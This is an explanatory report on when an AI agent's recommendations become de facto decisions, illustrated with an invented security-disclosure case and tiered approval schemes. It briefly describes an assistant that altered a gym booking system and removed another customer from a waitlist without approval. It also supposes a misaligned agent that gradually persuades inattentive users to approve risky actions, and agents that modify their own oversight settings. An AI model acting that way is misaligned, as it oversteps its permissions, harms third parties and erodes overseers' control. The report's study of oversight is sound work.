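# Human decision authority over AI agents: when a recommendation becomes a decision, and how AI influence is classified

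## How a security decision is made and where an AI agent enters it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. In software security, an agent can search a program for flaws, estimate how serious a flaw is, write a repair and draft the notice that warns users. Organisations that give agents this work often say that the agent only recommends and a person decides. Testing that claim requires knowing at what point in the work the decision is made, who has the right to make it, and what would happen if that person did nothing.

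### The stages of a decision

*Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026), a short position paper on decision-making in corporations, splits every action that changes something in a company into a trigger that starts the process, a decision about what to do, and an execution that makes the change, such as moving a machine, changing a file or placing an order with a supplier. The decision and the execution can each be followed by a check or safeguard, which the paper calls control. In one example from car manufacturing, a painted part arrives (trigger), an inspector or a machine judges whether the paint has a defect (decision), and the part goes to the reject pile or to the next station (execution). Marx and colleagues would let an AI system run the whole loop for a familiar part. For a new kind of part, they would leave the decision and execution to the AI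 system and give a human the control step.

Their model has no separate place for a recommendation. This matters little on a paint line, where the sorting immediately follows the judgement. In security work, days can pass between a proposal and its adoption, and the two often happen in different organisations. An older paper, *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983), includes the missing stage. It argues that when an organisation's decision-makers do not bear the financial risk of their decisions, those who propose a plan and carry it out (initiation and implementation) are kept separate from those who approve it and watch the results (ratification and monitoring).

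Together, the two accounts give five stages: trigger, recommendation, decision, execution and later check. A recommendation is an option the agent proposes, which has no effect until someone adopts it. A decision is the choice that settles what will be done, and execution carries it out. An agent has advisory status if it may recommend but nothing takes effect until a person chooses. It has decisional status if its choice takes effect without a person's prior approval. Status applies to each choice separately, so the same agent can have decisional status over which files it reads and advisory status over whether an email goes out.

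### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on the subject uses a different vocabulary, in which a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. These terms are imprecise, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes defining them by cause and effect. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that human's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces its decision by default and the human can prevent, change or override it. The paper compares the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch.

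Baum and Laux discuss an influential scale of automation on which human approval and human veto are neighbouring levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. If the reviewer has fallen asleep, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

A human on the loop can also act at different times. Baum and Laux call oversight synchronous when the human can still stop an individual action before it takes effect, and asynchronous when the human reads the logs afterwards and corrects the system's future behaviour. In anticipatory oversight, the human sets the limits of permitted action beforehand. Their example is a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to intervene, within thresholds a person chose earlier. Nobody approves the individual act of braking or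 can stop it, so for that act the human is out of the loop in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

Under these definitions, an agent with advisory status has a human in the loop, while an agent with decisional status has a human on the loop or no human at all.

Other papers use the same words differently. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and humans step in selectively, and "AI in the loop" for systems in which the human keeps final authority. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) has a broader definition of "human in the loop" that also covers people who give feedback or label data. So a supplier's assurance that there is "a human in the loop" doesn't establish whether the agent can act alone. The causal definition is the most useful of these because anyone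 can check it by taking the person away and seeing whether anything still happens.

In the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all interviewees agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected humans to move onto the loop. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted humans in the loop at the start and would "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

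### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose that Tarnpack, an invented library that unpacks compressed files, has a flaw. A library is code that other programmers build into their own software instead of writing it themselves, and thousands of products include Tarnpack. Its maintainers are a few volunteers who accept changes to the code and release new versions.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps people handle reports of security flaws. Its *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* names the parties involved in such a case. The finder identifies the flaw, and the reporter notifies the vendor, who makes or maintains the product. Deployers have to install the fix on their own systems, and a coordinator may help the others work together. One party can hold several roles. Here, a security firm is both finder and reporter, and the maintainers are the vendor.

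**Discovery.** The trigger is the firm's choice to have an agent read Tarnpack's public source code. The agent notices that each compressed file records the size of its contents, and that Tarnpack reserves that much memory without checking the figure. An attacker could enter a small size, supply more data than that and overwrite the neighbouring memory, perhaps with their own instructions. This is a vulnerability, which CERT/CC defines as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. Example code that only shows the flaw exists is called a proof of concept. The agent writes one, a small file that makes Tarnpack crash. The firm chooses whether to run it on its own test machine, but running it on anyone else's machine is the owner's choice.

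**Triage** means checking whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is. Suppose the agent marked forty suspicious places in the code, dismissed thirty-nine and passed one to an engineer. The engineer has the right to decide whether the firm reports that one. The agent had decisional status over the other thirty-nine because its dismissals took effect and no person saw them, though probably no one intended this. If one of those thirty-nine was a real flaw, no later approval step will catch it.

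**Private report.** The engineer sends the finding in confidence to the maintainers, who do their own triage. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* lists four possible verdicts: the software is working as intended, the report is really a feature request, the problem is an ordinary bug, or it is a vulnerability. The verdict belongs to the maintainers, who need to know the versions involved and the steps that reproduce the behaviour.

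They also need some idea of urgency, which usually comes from a severity score of 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). For version 3 of the system, NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, classes 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or more as critical. The agent proposes 8.8 for Tarnpack. Scores depend partly on people's judgement, and Rapid7 (2023), a security company, attributes part of the variation in them to the assessor's interpretation and bias. It also points out that vendors and researchers can supply only the base part of a score, which describes the flaw itself. Each organisation has to supply the part that reflects its own circumstances. A web service that unpacks files uploaded by strangers is at much greater risk from the Tarnpack flaw than an office that opens only its own backups.

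Reporters and maintainers also negotiate the length of the embargo, the period during which everyone involved keeps the flaw secret. Reporters typically state what they will accept, and OpenSSF's guide advises maintainers to argue for more time if they need it. The guide lists customary limits of at most 14 days on a mailing list for distributors of open-source systems, 45 days at CERT/CC even if no fix exists, and 90 days at Google. A longer embargo gives maintainers more time but leaves users exposed for longer to any attacker who has found the same flaw. If the talks fail, the maintainers cannot enforce silence. Reporters may publish when they want, according to Eclipse Foundation's *EF Security Training Part 2 Section 3 Coordinated disclosures and embargoes* (2025).

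**Fix.** The maintainers choose the repair and work on it in private, because an attacker could learn about the flaw from a public test of the patch. According to OpenSSF's guide, the drawback is that with fewer people looking, the patch may fail to solve the problem or may break something else. The agent can write a patch for Tarnpack in minutes, but the patch remains a recommendation until a maintainer accepts it into the code. Several patches may be reasonable. One rejects any file whose stated size is wrong, which is safe but also rejects some harmless files that sloppy software produced. Another tolerates such files but is more complicated. If time runs out, the maintainers can release a partial fix that makes the attack much harder, as long as they tell users it is partial.

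**CVE record.** Meanwhile somebody requests a CVE number. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each flaw an identifier and a record so that people know they are discussing the same one. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers, and the product's maker is often a CNA. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, the CNA whose remit best fits the product has the first opportunity to assign a number. The rules leave it a lot of discretion. Suppose the missing size check appears in two of Tarnpack's routines. The CNA should assign two numbers if each routine could be fixed independently, and one if it cannot tell. If, after a good-faith effort, a CNA cannot reach a clear decision on whether to assign a number, it should lean towards assigning one. A firm that disagrees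 can open a dispute.

**Release and publication.** The maintainers choose the date, within the terms they agreed with the reporter. OpenSSF's guide recommends a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, so that administrators have working days left to install the update. The maintainers may also warn large service providers in advance, though this means more people know about the flaw before the fix is out. On the chosen date, they release the new version and publish an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and names the affected versions. The CNA should publish the CVE record within 24 hours of making the number public and must do so within 72. Holding back the technical details gains a few days at most, since attackers can usually work out the attack by comparing the old code with the new. Unlike nearly every other step in the process, publication is irreversible.

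**Installation.** On the day Tarnpack's fix is released, almost nobody is using it. CERT/CC distinguish a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance, which is a particular installed copy. The maintainers repair the product, but each copy's deployer has the right to choose whether and when to install the fix. A deployer may have reasons to wait, such as a hospital system that must not restart during the day. Some copies may already be safe because of how their owners configured them. If Tarnpack is part of another company's product, that company has to build and ship its own update before its customers can install the fix.

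In CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the reporter later confirms that the fix works, and deployers send feedback to the vendor. If the fix turns out to be incomplete, the CNA may treat the remaining flaw as a new vulnerability with a new number, and the process starts again.

### Who decided?

The choices in the Tarnpack case belong to at least four parties: the firm, the maintainers, the CNA and every deployer. An agent can prepare all of these choices. The engineer at the firm opens a finished report with a score of 8.8 and a proposed embargo of 90 days. A maintainer receives a patch that has passed its tests, and a hospital administrator finds a request to install the update at two in the morning. Each reads a summary, finds nothing wrong and approves.

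By the causal definition, all of them are in the loop. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", but they also say that a person's causal position does not settle whether they formed their judgement independently of the system or through it. The engineer who read only the agent's summary could have refused, but had no other information about the flaw on which to base a refusal, and never learned of the thirty-nine places that the agent dismissed. It also does not help that, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* observes, agents now send their approval requests to the people using them, so the person who wants the job finished is also supposed to oversee it. The engineer, the maintainer and the administrator each had formal authority (the right to decide), but perhaps not real authority (effective control over what was decided).

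## How a recommendation turns into the decision

The terms formal authority and real authority come from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses them to explain why people with the right to decide often have little control over what happens. Shareholders have limited control over their board, for instance, and top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. The paper attributes this to unequal information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but has little reason to if the subordinate knows much more about the matter and wants roughly the same outcome.

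### The arithmetic of control

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal has the right to decide and an agent looks for projects to propose. The agent is a human subordinate, but an AI agent can fill the same role. The possible projects look alike until someone investigates them, and at least one is so harmful that choosing none is better than choosing blindly. The principal's own investigation succeeds with probability E and the agent's with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the agent proposed. If only the agent is informed, it proposes the project it prefers and she approves it. The agent therefore has real authority with probability e(1−E), even though the principal always has the right to decide.

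If a reviewer investigates 10% of cases and learns all she needs to know about each, and an agent is informed in 95% of cases, the agent has real authority in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of all cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the reviewer controls 100 and the agent controls 855, and in the other 45 neither knows enough to act. If she doubles her effort and investigates 20%, the agent's share falls only to 76%. She would have to investigate more than 47% of cases to bring it below half.

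Losing control is not always harmful. Aghion and Tirole use a parameter, α, for how well the two parties' aims fit together, which in the simplest version of their model is the probability that both prefer the same project. If α is 0.95, the agent's proposal differs from what an informed reviewer would have chosen in about 43 of its 855 cases. The reviewer approves those too, because she can't tell them apart from the rest.

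In the model, a sensible principal also checks less when the agent is better informed. If her preferred project is worth B, becoming informed gains her (1 − αe)B, before subtracting the cost of the effort. With α at 0.9, this gain is 0.55B when the agent is informed half the time and about 0.15B when it is informed 95% of the time. Improving the agent therefore increases its real authority both because it knows more and because the reviewer has less reason to check.

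One part of the theory probably does not apply to AI. Human subordinates put less effort into finding good projects if their boss keeps overruling them, so Aghion and Tirole argue that the boss must give up some control to encourage initiative. An AI agent presumably does not put in less effort after being overruled, which removes one of the main arguments for supervising it lightly.

### Four routes from advice to decision

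In the model, an uninformed reviewer approves because she has no better basis for a decision. A reviewer who could form her own view may still approve because of how the organisation has arranged the work. The agent's recommendation can become the decision because the agent selects the options, its answer becomes the default, disagreement requires a justification, or there is too much to review.

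**The agent selects the options.** *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives people see can shape a decision without any right to approve it. The Tarnpack agent did this when it dismissed thirty-nine of its forty findings. An agent also does this if it writes two reasonable patches and sends the maintainer only one. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, traces this influence to an even earlier point, when a system defines what the decision is about by turning need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. For example, a maintainer who receives a severity score of 8.8 is already thinking about urgency in terms of that scale.

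Asking the agent for more options may not help, because, as Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set*, its supplier has already limited which options it can propose. Park also argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority, even if managers keep the final sign-off. To test for such limits, he gave four language models 20 business scenarios with two options each and varied the circumstances to see whether their recommendations changed. Two of the models were Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, which adjusts a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. After the training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. Some of that rigidity is surely desirable, since the same training blocks harmful advice, but a company that buys such a model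 can't easily tell which options it will almost never recommend.

**The AI system's answer becomes the default.** *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) found this in interviews with 16 workers in the United States who had each used an AI system at work for at least three months. Six were physicians, five worked in banks, and the study classed the other five as management: a recruiting director, a marketing manager, a supply chain analyst and two crew members at a chain. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes, took place at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system.

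The physicians' systems flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses, and evaluating and overriding them was a normal part of the job. At the banks, the system approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain the result to customers. In the management group, the system's output had become the expected course of action. The recruiting director said the AI recommendation was now the starting point and the team usually went with it.

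This finding rests on little evidence. Only two of the sixteen, the recruiting director and the marketing manager, used systems that made recommendations of this kind. The other three in their group received schedules or allocations. Each kind of system was also used mostly in one line of work, so the study cannot separate the effect of the system's role from that of the profession. It does show that a tool that formally only recommends can set the default in a real workplace, but not how often this happens. People also do not always follow a default. One crew member said that staff followed the scheduling system for a while after an inspection and then went back to doing what they wanted.

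**Departing from the recommendation needs a justification.** The recruiting director also said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Only people who disagreed with the recommendation had to explain themselves to the team. Lee and colleagues used this feature to sort recommending systems into the management category, so it can't also count as a finding about that category. The comparison with the physicians is still informative, because both groups received recommendations but their workplaces had different expectations of someone who disagreed.

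A recommendation can become the decision even when the reviewer distrusts the system. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that employees may have to follow a system's recommendations despite distrusting it, and that organisational rules can give a machine's output authority, even though the machine does not hold that authority as a human office-holder would. A company can create such a rule by accident, for example with a form that lets reviewers approve with one click but requires a written reason to reject. Requiring a written reason for both would remove the imbalance but slow down every approval.

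**High volume leaves too little time to check.** Suppose checking one security finding properly takes 30 minutes. An engineer who does nothing else for eight hours can check 16. If the agent sends 160 findings a day and she has to answer them all, she investigates 10%, as in the earlier example. If the agent becomes twice as fast and sends 320, she investigates 5%, and the agent's real authority rises from 85.5% to just over 90% even though it is no better informed. Aghion and Tirole describe the same effect in a manager with too many subordinates, who has little time to learn about each project and ends up endorsing many bad ones.

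Urgency has a similar effect. In their model, the shorter the period in which a project is useful, the more likely the principal is to approve it after a cursory look. Their example is external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they only get involved once it is finished. A maintainer who first sees a patch on the last day of an embargo is in a similar position.

### Measuring the agent's influence

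The easiest measures for organisations to collect are the agreement rate, the share of recommendations the reviewer accepts unchanged, and the override rate, the share the reviewer rejects or changes. The two add up to 100%, so reporting both adds no information. Neither measures influence, which depends on what the reviewer would have done without the recommendation.

For numerical judgements, researchers often use the weight of advice:

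weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose the engineer first gives the Tarnpack flaw a severity of 6.8, sees the agent's 8.8 and settles on 8.4. She has moved 1.6 of the 2.0 points towards the agent's score, so the weight is 0.8. According to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a weight of 0 means no revision and 1 means full adoption. Values outside that range are possible, and the measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first judgement. If her first score had been 8.7 and her final one 8.9, the weight would be 2, although she had hardly moved. If she had started at 8.8, the formula would divide by zero. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, mentions as a rough benchmark that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's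 own estimate.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then showed them an AI-generated portfolio and let them revise their choice. Most participants (81%) revised it, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation, making about half of the suggested adjustment. As a second measure of influence, the researchers randomly assigned people an aggressive or a conservative recommendation, and about 37% of the difference between the two appeared in the final portfolios. Adding a short explanation had no detectable effect. The recommendations came from models of spring 2024, and a current system might be more persuasive. An override rate would have been a poor measure of this influence, because someone who moves only halfway towards the advice counts as overriding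 it.

Random assignment of this kind could work in security whenever two answers are acceptable. An agent could recommend the strict Tarnpack patch in a random half of similar cases and the tolerant one in the rest. If maintainers choose the strict patch 85% of the time when the agent recommends it and 15% of the time when it recommends the tolerant one, the recommendation accounts for the 70-percentage-point difference.

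Many decisions are not numerical, however. For a choice between two options, the natural measure is the share of cases whose outcome changes because the reviewer saw the advice. Suppose an agent sorts 1,000 reports into vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs. Working alone, the reviewers would have agreed with the agent in 900 cases. After seeing its advice, they agree in 980. The advice therefore changed the outcome in 80 of the 100 cases where they would have disagreed.

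The company's records show 98% agreement and a 2% override rate. Two other groups of reviewers could produce exactly the same records:

| Reviewers | Same answer as the agent, working alone | Same answer after advice | Agreement rate | Override rate | Outcomes changed | Disagreements in which the agent prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmoved by the advice | 980 | 980 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0 of 20 |
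| The example above | 900 | 980 | 98% | 2% | 8% | 80 of 100 |
| Would have answered very differently | 500 | 980 | 98% | 2% | 48% | 480 of 500 |

The first group makes its own decisions and happens to agree with the agent, while the third group has almost no effect on the result. Collecting more approval records would not help distinguish these groups, because the records don't include the figure in the second column.

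If a₀ is the share of answers that match the agent's without advice and a₁ is the share that match with it, the agent prevails in (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀) of disagreements, here 0.08 / 0.10 = 80%. This is a net figure. If ten of 1,000 reviewers would have agreed with the agent but rejected its answer after reading its reasons, ninety others must have switched to it.

The measured rate of AI influence also depends on whether it is calculated over all cases or only over disagreements. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. If they had disagreed with the algorithm in 35% of cases, they would have given way in one disagreement out of five. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) looked specifically at disagreements, using ten datasets with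 over 41,000 human decisions. People adopted the AI's opposing answer in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Both figures are far below the invented 80%, but many of the participants were online recruits who did not have to defend a disagreement to their team or clear a queue of 160 findings.

### Finding out what reviewers would have done

A company can get the missing figure from a shadow run, in which it records what the agent would have decided while people make the decisions without seeing the agent's output. Engineers already test automatic controllers this way. In the shadow mode that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, a new controller logs the actions it would have taken while the existing one stays in charge. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a shadow run in a rental-assistance programme. In September 2022, a model listed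 100 people at risk of becoming homeless, and the programme kept distributing aid as usual. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. The list overlapped little with the people the programme had chosen to help, so following it would have sent much of the aid to different people.

In the invented case, the company could find the 900 with a shadow run, then switch the advice on and observe the 980. But the reports may have become easier in the meantime, or the reviewers more experienced, and either change could explain part of the difference.

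A company can avoid this problem by having the agent assess every case but hiding its answer from the reviewers in a random selection of them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a field experiment with this design, in which a judge received risk scores and a recommendation about pretrial release in randomly selected cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) shows how such data can also be used to compare the accuracy of people alone, people with AI and AI alone. In the trial it analyses, the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. A company therefore needs to check both whether the advice changes decisions and whether it improves them.

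Suppose the company withholds the agent's advice in 200 of its 1,000 cases, and reviewers match the agent in 180 of them. In the other 800, they match it in 784. The estimated effect of the advice is 98% − 90% = 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way. That is enough to rule out the case in the table where advice doesn't move reviewers, but a precise figure would need more cases.

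For the test to work, reviewers must use the original material, because a summary written by the agent would carry its influence into the cases that are supposed to be free of it. They also need to see a sample of what the agent dismissed, or the test will miss decisions like the thirty-nine in the Tarnpack case. Even then, a reviewer who has read 500 of the agent's reports may have learned to judge cases as it does, and would then agree with it even when its answer is hidden. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about experiments in which people see an algorithm's output repeatedly.

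Reviewers can also influence what an agent recommends. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that subordinates censor themselves when they know a proposal would be rejected. An AI agent trained on past approvals might likewise propose only what its reviewers tend to accept. They would then almost never overrule it, because their earlier decisions had shaped its recommendations.

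### Deferring to a better-informed adviser

Someone could accept all of this and still see nothing wrong. People rely on surgeons, lawyers and accountants who know more than they do, and a patient who follows a surgeon's advice has still decided to have the operation. Aghion and Tirole's own model supports this view, since its uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal because that is her best option.

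Deferring to an agent can be rational, and choosing to do so is a decision about whom to rely on. If the engineer decides in January to accept the agent's severity scores, and the agent then scores 1,000 flaws, she has made one decision and the agent has in effect made 1,000. Those are de facto decisions by the agent because anyone asking why a particular flaw received an 8.8 would have to look at how the agent scored it. The term does not imply that the engineer was careless.

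Whether her decision in January was good depends on how often the agent is informed and how closely its aims match hers. The principal in the model knows both, but a real reviewer has to learn them from past cases that somebody checked independently. If everyone defers to the agent, nobody does those checks. A patient can at least rely on the surgeon's training, licence and record with other patients.

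The model's result also depends on how much harm a bad proposal can do. Aghion and Tirole assume that no proposal the agent makes would leave the principal worse off than doing nothing. They note that if some proposals would, she should withhold approval until the agent has given her verifiable information that rules those out. Suppose a good proposal gains 1 unit, a bad one loses L, and 95% are good. Approving without looking produces a net gain on average only if 0.95 is greater than 0.05 × L, so L must be below 19. The loss from a wrong severity score that someone can correct the next day is probably below that limit, but the loss from publishing the details of a flaw before a fix exists, which nobody can undo, may not be.

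The engineer can check the agent's claim that the small file crashes Tarnpack by running it, but the agent's assurance that thirty-nine other places are harmless is unverified until somebody looks at them. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* sets a similar standard for approval in general, requiring that the person be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or refer it to someone else.

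Aghion and Tirole also distinguish rubber-stamping from voluntarily giving up authority. A superior may let minor matters pass, even when she would have chosen differently, and step in only when the stakes are high. To do this, she must know which matters are minor. A reviewer who leaves that judgement to the agent as well has given up more authority than she intended. Whether the law then regards the machine as the decision-maker is a separate question, which the EU's Court of Justice considered in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

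## Tiers that classify AI influence on outcomes

An organisation needs many past cases to measure an agent's influence, but it has to set the required level of human involvement before it has them. Organisations usually do this with tiers, which are classes of AI uses or actions that each have a fixed requirement for human involvement. Published scales classify by different criteria. Some rank how far the computer, rather than the person, chooses and acts. Others rank how much an output counts towards a decision and how serious a mistake would be, or sort individual actions by whether anyone can undo them. The same agent can therefore rank low on one scale and high on another, even when both are applied correctly.

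### Who chooses and who acts

Many later scales adapt the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater machines. The scale includes the approval and veto levels that Baum and Laux compared. The last column below adds the terms advisory and decisional status, which are not part of the original.

| Level | What the computer does | Status |
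|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the human decides and acts alone | None |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Advisory |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advisory |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advisory |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Advisory |
| 6 | Gives the human limited time to veto, then acts | Decisional |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Decisional |
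| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Decisional |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it chooses to | Decisional |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | Decisional |

The computer goes from advising to deciding between levels 5 and 6, but the human's control shrinks well before that. The computer shows her every option at level 2 but only one at level 4, so by level 4 it has done most of the choosing.

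However, most jobs have parts that differ, and a single number can't show those differences. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation, and the right level depends partly on how serious an error at that stage would be.

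In the Tarnpack case, information acquisition was highly automated, because the agent read the source code unaided. Implementation was at a low level of automation, because the engineer sent the report herself. Decision selection was at about level 4. The thirty-nine dismissals are harder to classify. They look like analysis, because the agent was working out which findings were real, but each one also decided that the firm would do nothing about that piece of code. A firm that classifies dismissals as analysis can automate them completely and still claim that a person selects every decision.

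*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. This is separate from capability and from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy, while a far more capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

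Their scale has five levels:

- **Level 1, operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- **Level 2, collaborator:** both make plans and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant:** the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
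- **Level 4, approver:** the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants a sign-off on a consequential action.
- **Level 5, observer:** the user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses the running example of an agent that writes a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3, the agent may ask the user what the report should be like. At level 4, it picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. If the user refuses, the agent offers other formats, but it still chooses which ones to offer.

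Approval is therefore near the top of this scale, whereas it is in the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's. If a company calls its agent low-autonomy because a person approves its actions, Feng and colleagues would classify that agent as highly autonomous. They list rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at level 4. They also raise the possibility that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Their definition of a user includes other AI agents, so a level 4 agent might have an approver but no human involved. They suggest that outside bodies could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, but a certificate would need to specify who the approver is.

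### Weight and consequence

In *Software as a Medical Device*, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (2014), a group of national regulators, classifies software by both how much its output matters to the healthcare decision and how serious the patient's condition is. The patient's condition matters because knowing that a doctor approves each recommendation is of limited use to a regulator who doesn't know whether the recommendations concern a mild rash or a stroke.

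Software that informs clinical management supplies options or background information and does not trigger any immediate or near-term action. Software that drives it guides the next steps, for example by triaging patients or helping with a diagnosis. In the highest class, software treats or diagnoses, and someone acts on its output immediately or soon afterwards. Category IV has the highest impact on patients:

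| Patient's condition | Informs | Drives | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Software that only informs can therefore be in the same category as software that diagnoses, if the condition it deals with is more serious.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar pair of measures for AI models that produce evidence about drugs. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, combines model influence with decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes relative to the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be.

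In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants need monitoring in hospital. The model's influence and the consequence of a mistake are both high. In another example, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A mistake could still harm patients, but the manufacturer also measures sample vials from each batch, so the model has less influence.

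Under the FDA's definition, a company can reduce a model's influence by adding independent evidence, without changing the model. In security, a second severity score from an engineer who hasn't seen the agent's score would count as independent evidence. The definition is a stricter test than whether a human is in the loop, because approval by an engineer who has read only the agent's summary adds no evidence and leaves the agent's influence unchanged.

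Both schemes start from the use that a manufacturer or sponsor describes, which may differ from actual use. A tool that its maker classes as informing decisions may drive them in practice, and its class would then be too low. Something similar happened with a recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed, for whom an AI recommendation became the usual starting point. An organisation would only find out that the class was too low by measuring the tool's influence, for example by withholding its advice in randomly selected cases.

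### Tiers for single actions

A security agent might read a file, edit a ticket, email an outside researcher and delete a record within a minute. A security team can set a separate tier for each kind of action: reading, changing, sending, spending and deleting. A single tier for the whole agent would either require approval for every file it reads or let it delete records without approval. Reading alters nothing, though it can expose secrets. An agent can usually re-enable a user's account after disabling it, but it can't unsend an email, and it can recover deleted data only if a copy exists.

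An action can be irreversible even when little is at stake. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not undo the removal. Because only a place in a gym class was at stake, a rule based on stakes alone would probably have let the assistant act without asking.

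Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by risk and reversibility. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent performs them on its own. Notify actions are medium-risk, and the agent performs them with an operator's knowledge. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and need a person's explicit approval. AWS recommends encoding the tiers as rules that a gateway enforces before the agent can execute anything, so that the restriction doesn't depend on the agent following written instructions.

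AWS also recommends an automated filter that removes actions that break the organisation's policies before a reviewer sees them. The reviewer receives the ambiguous cases, each with the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of impact and a history of the agent's actions. This should reduce the number of cases to review, although the reviewer still depends largely on the agent's account of each one.

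If no reviewer responds in time, AWS would send the request to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. The action stays at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale if the default treats silence as refusal, but moves to level 6 if it treats silence as consent. At level 6, the agent gains decisional status whenever reviewers are too busy to respond in time.

*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) proposes a similar scheme with four tiers: auto, notify, approve and forbid. The forbid tier covers actions that an agent should never take on its own, such as modifying its oversight settings. Either several people must authorise these actions, or the organisation removes the agent's ability to take them. The notify tier is stricter than AWS's because the user must have enough time to revoke the action.

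For software, Bahidika's illustrative defaults put reading a code repository in the auto tier, opening a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in notify, and merging the change into the main version in approve. The notify default would fail badly for Tarnpack, because a public pull request that adds the missing size check shows attackers where the flaw is, and somebody may copy it before a maintainer revokes it. Bahidika warns that tiers depend on context and expects each organisation to make its own assignments. Sending an email might be in the auto tier inside a test environment but in approve when it comes from an executive's account.

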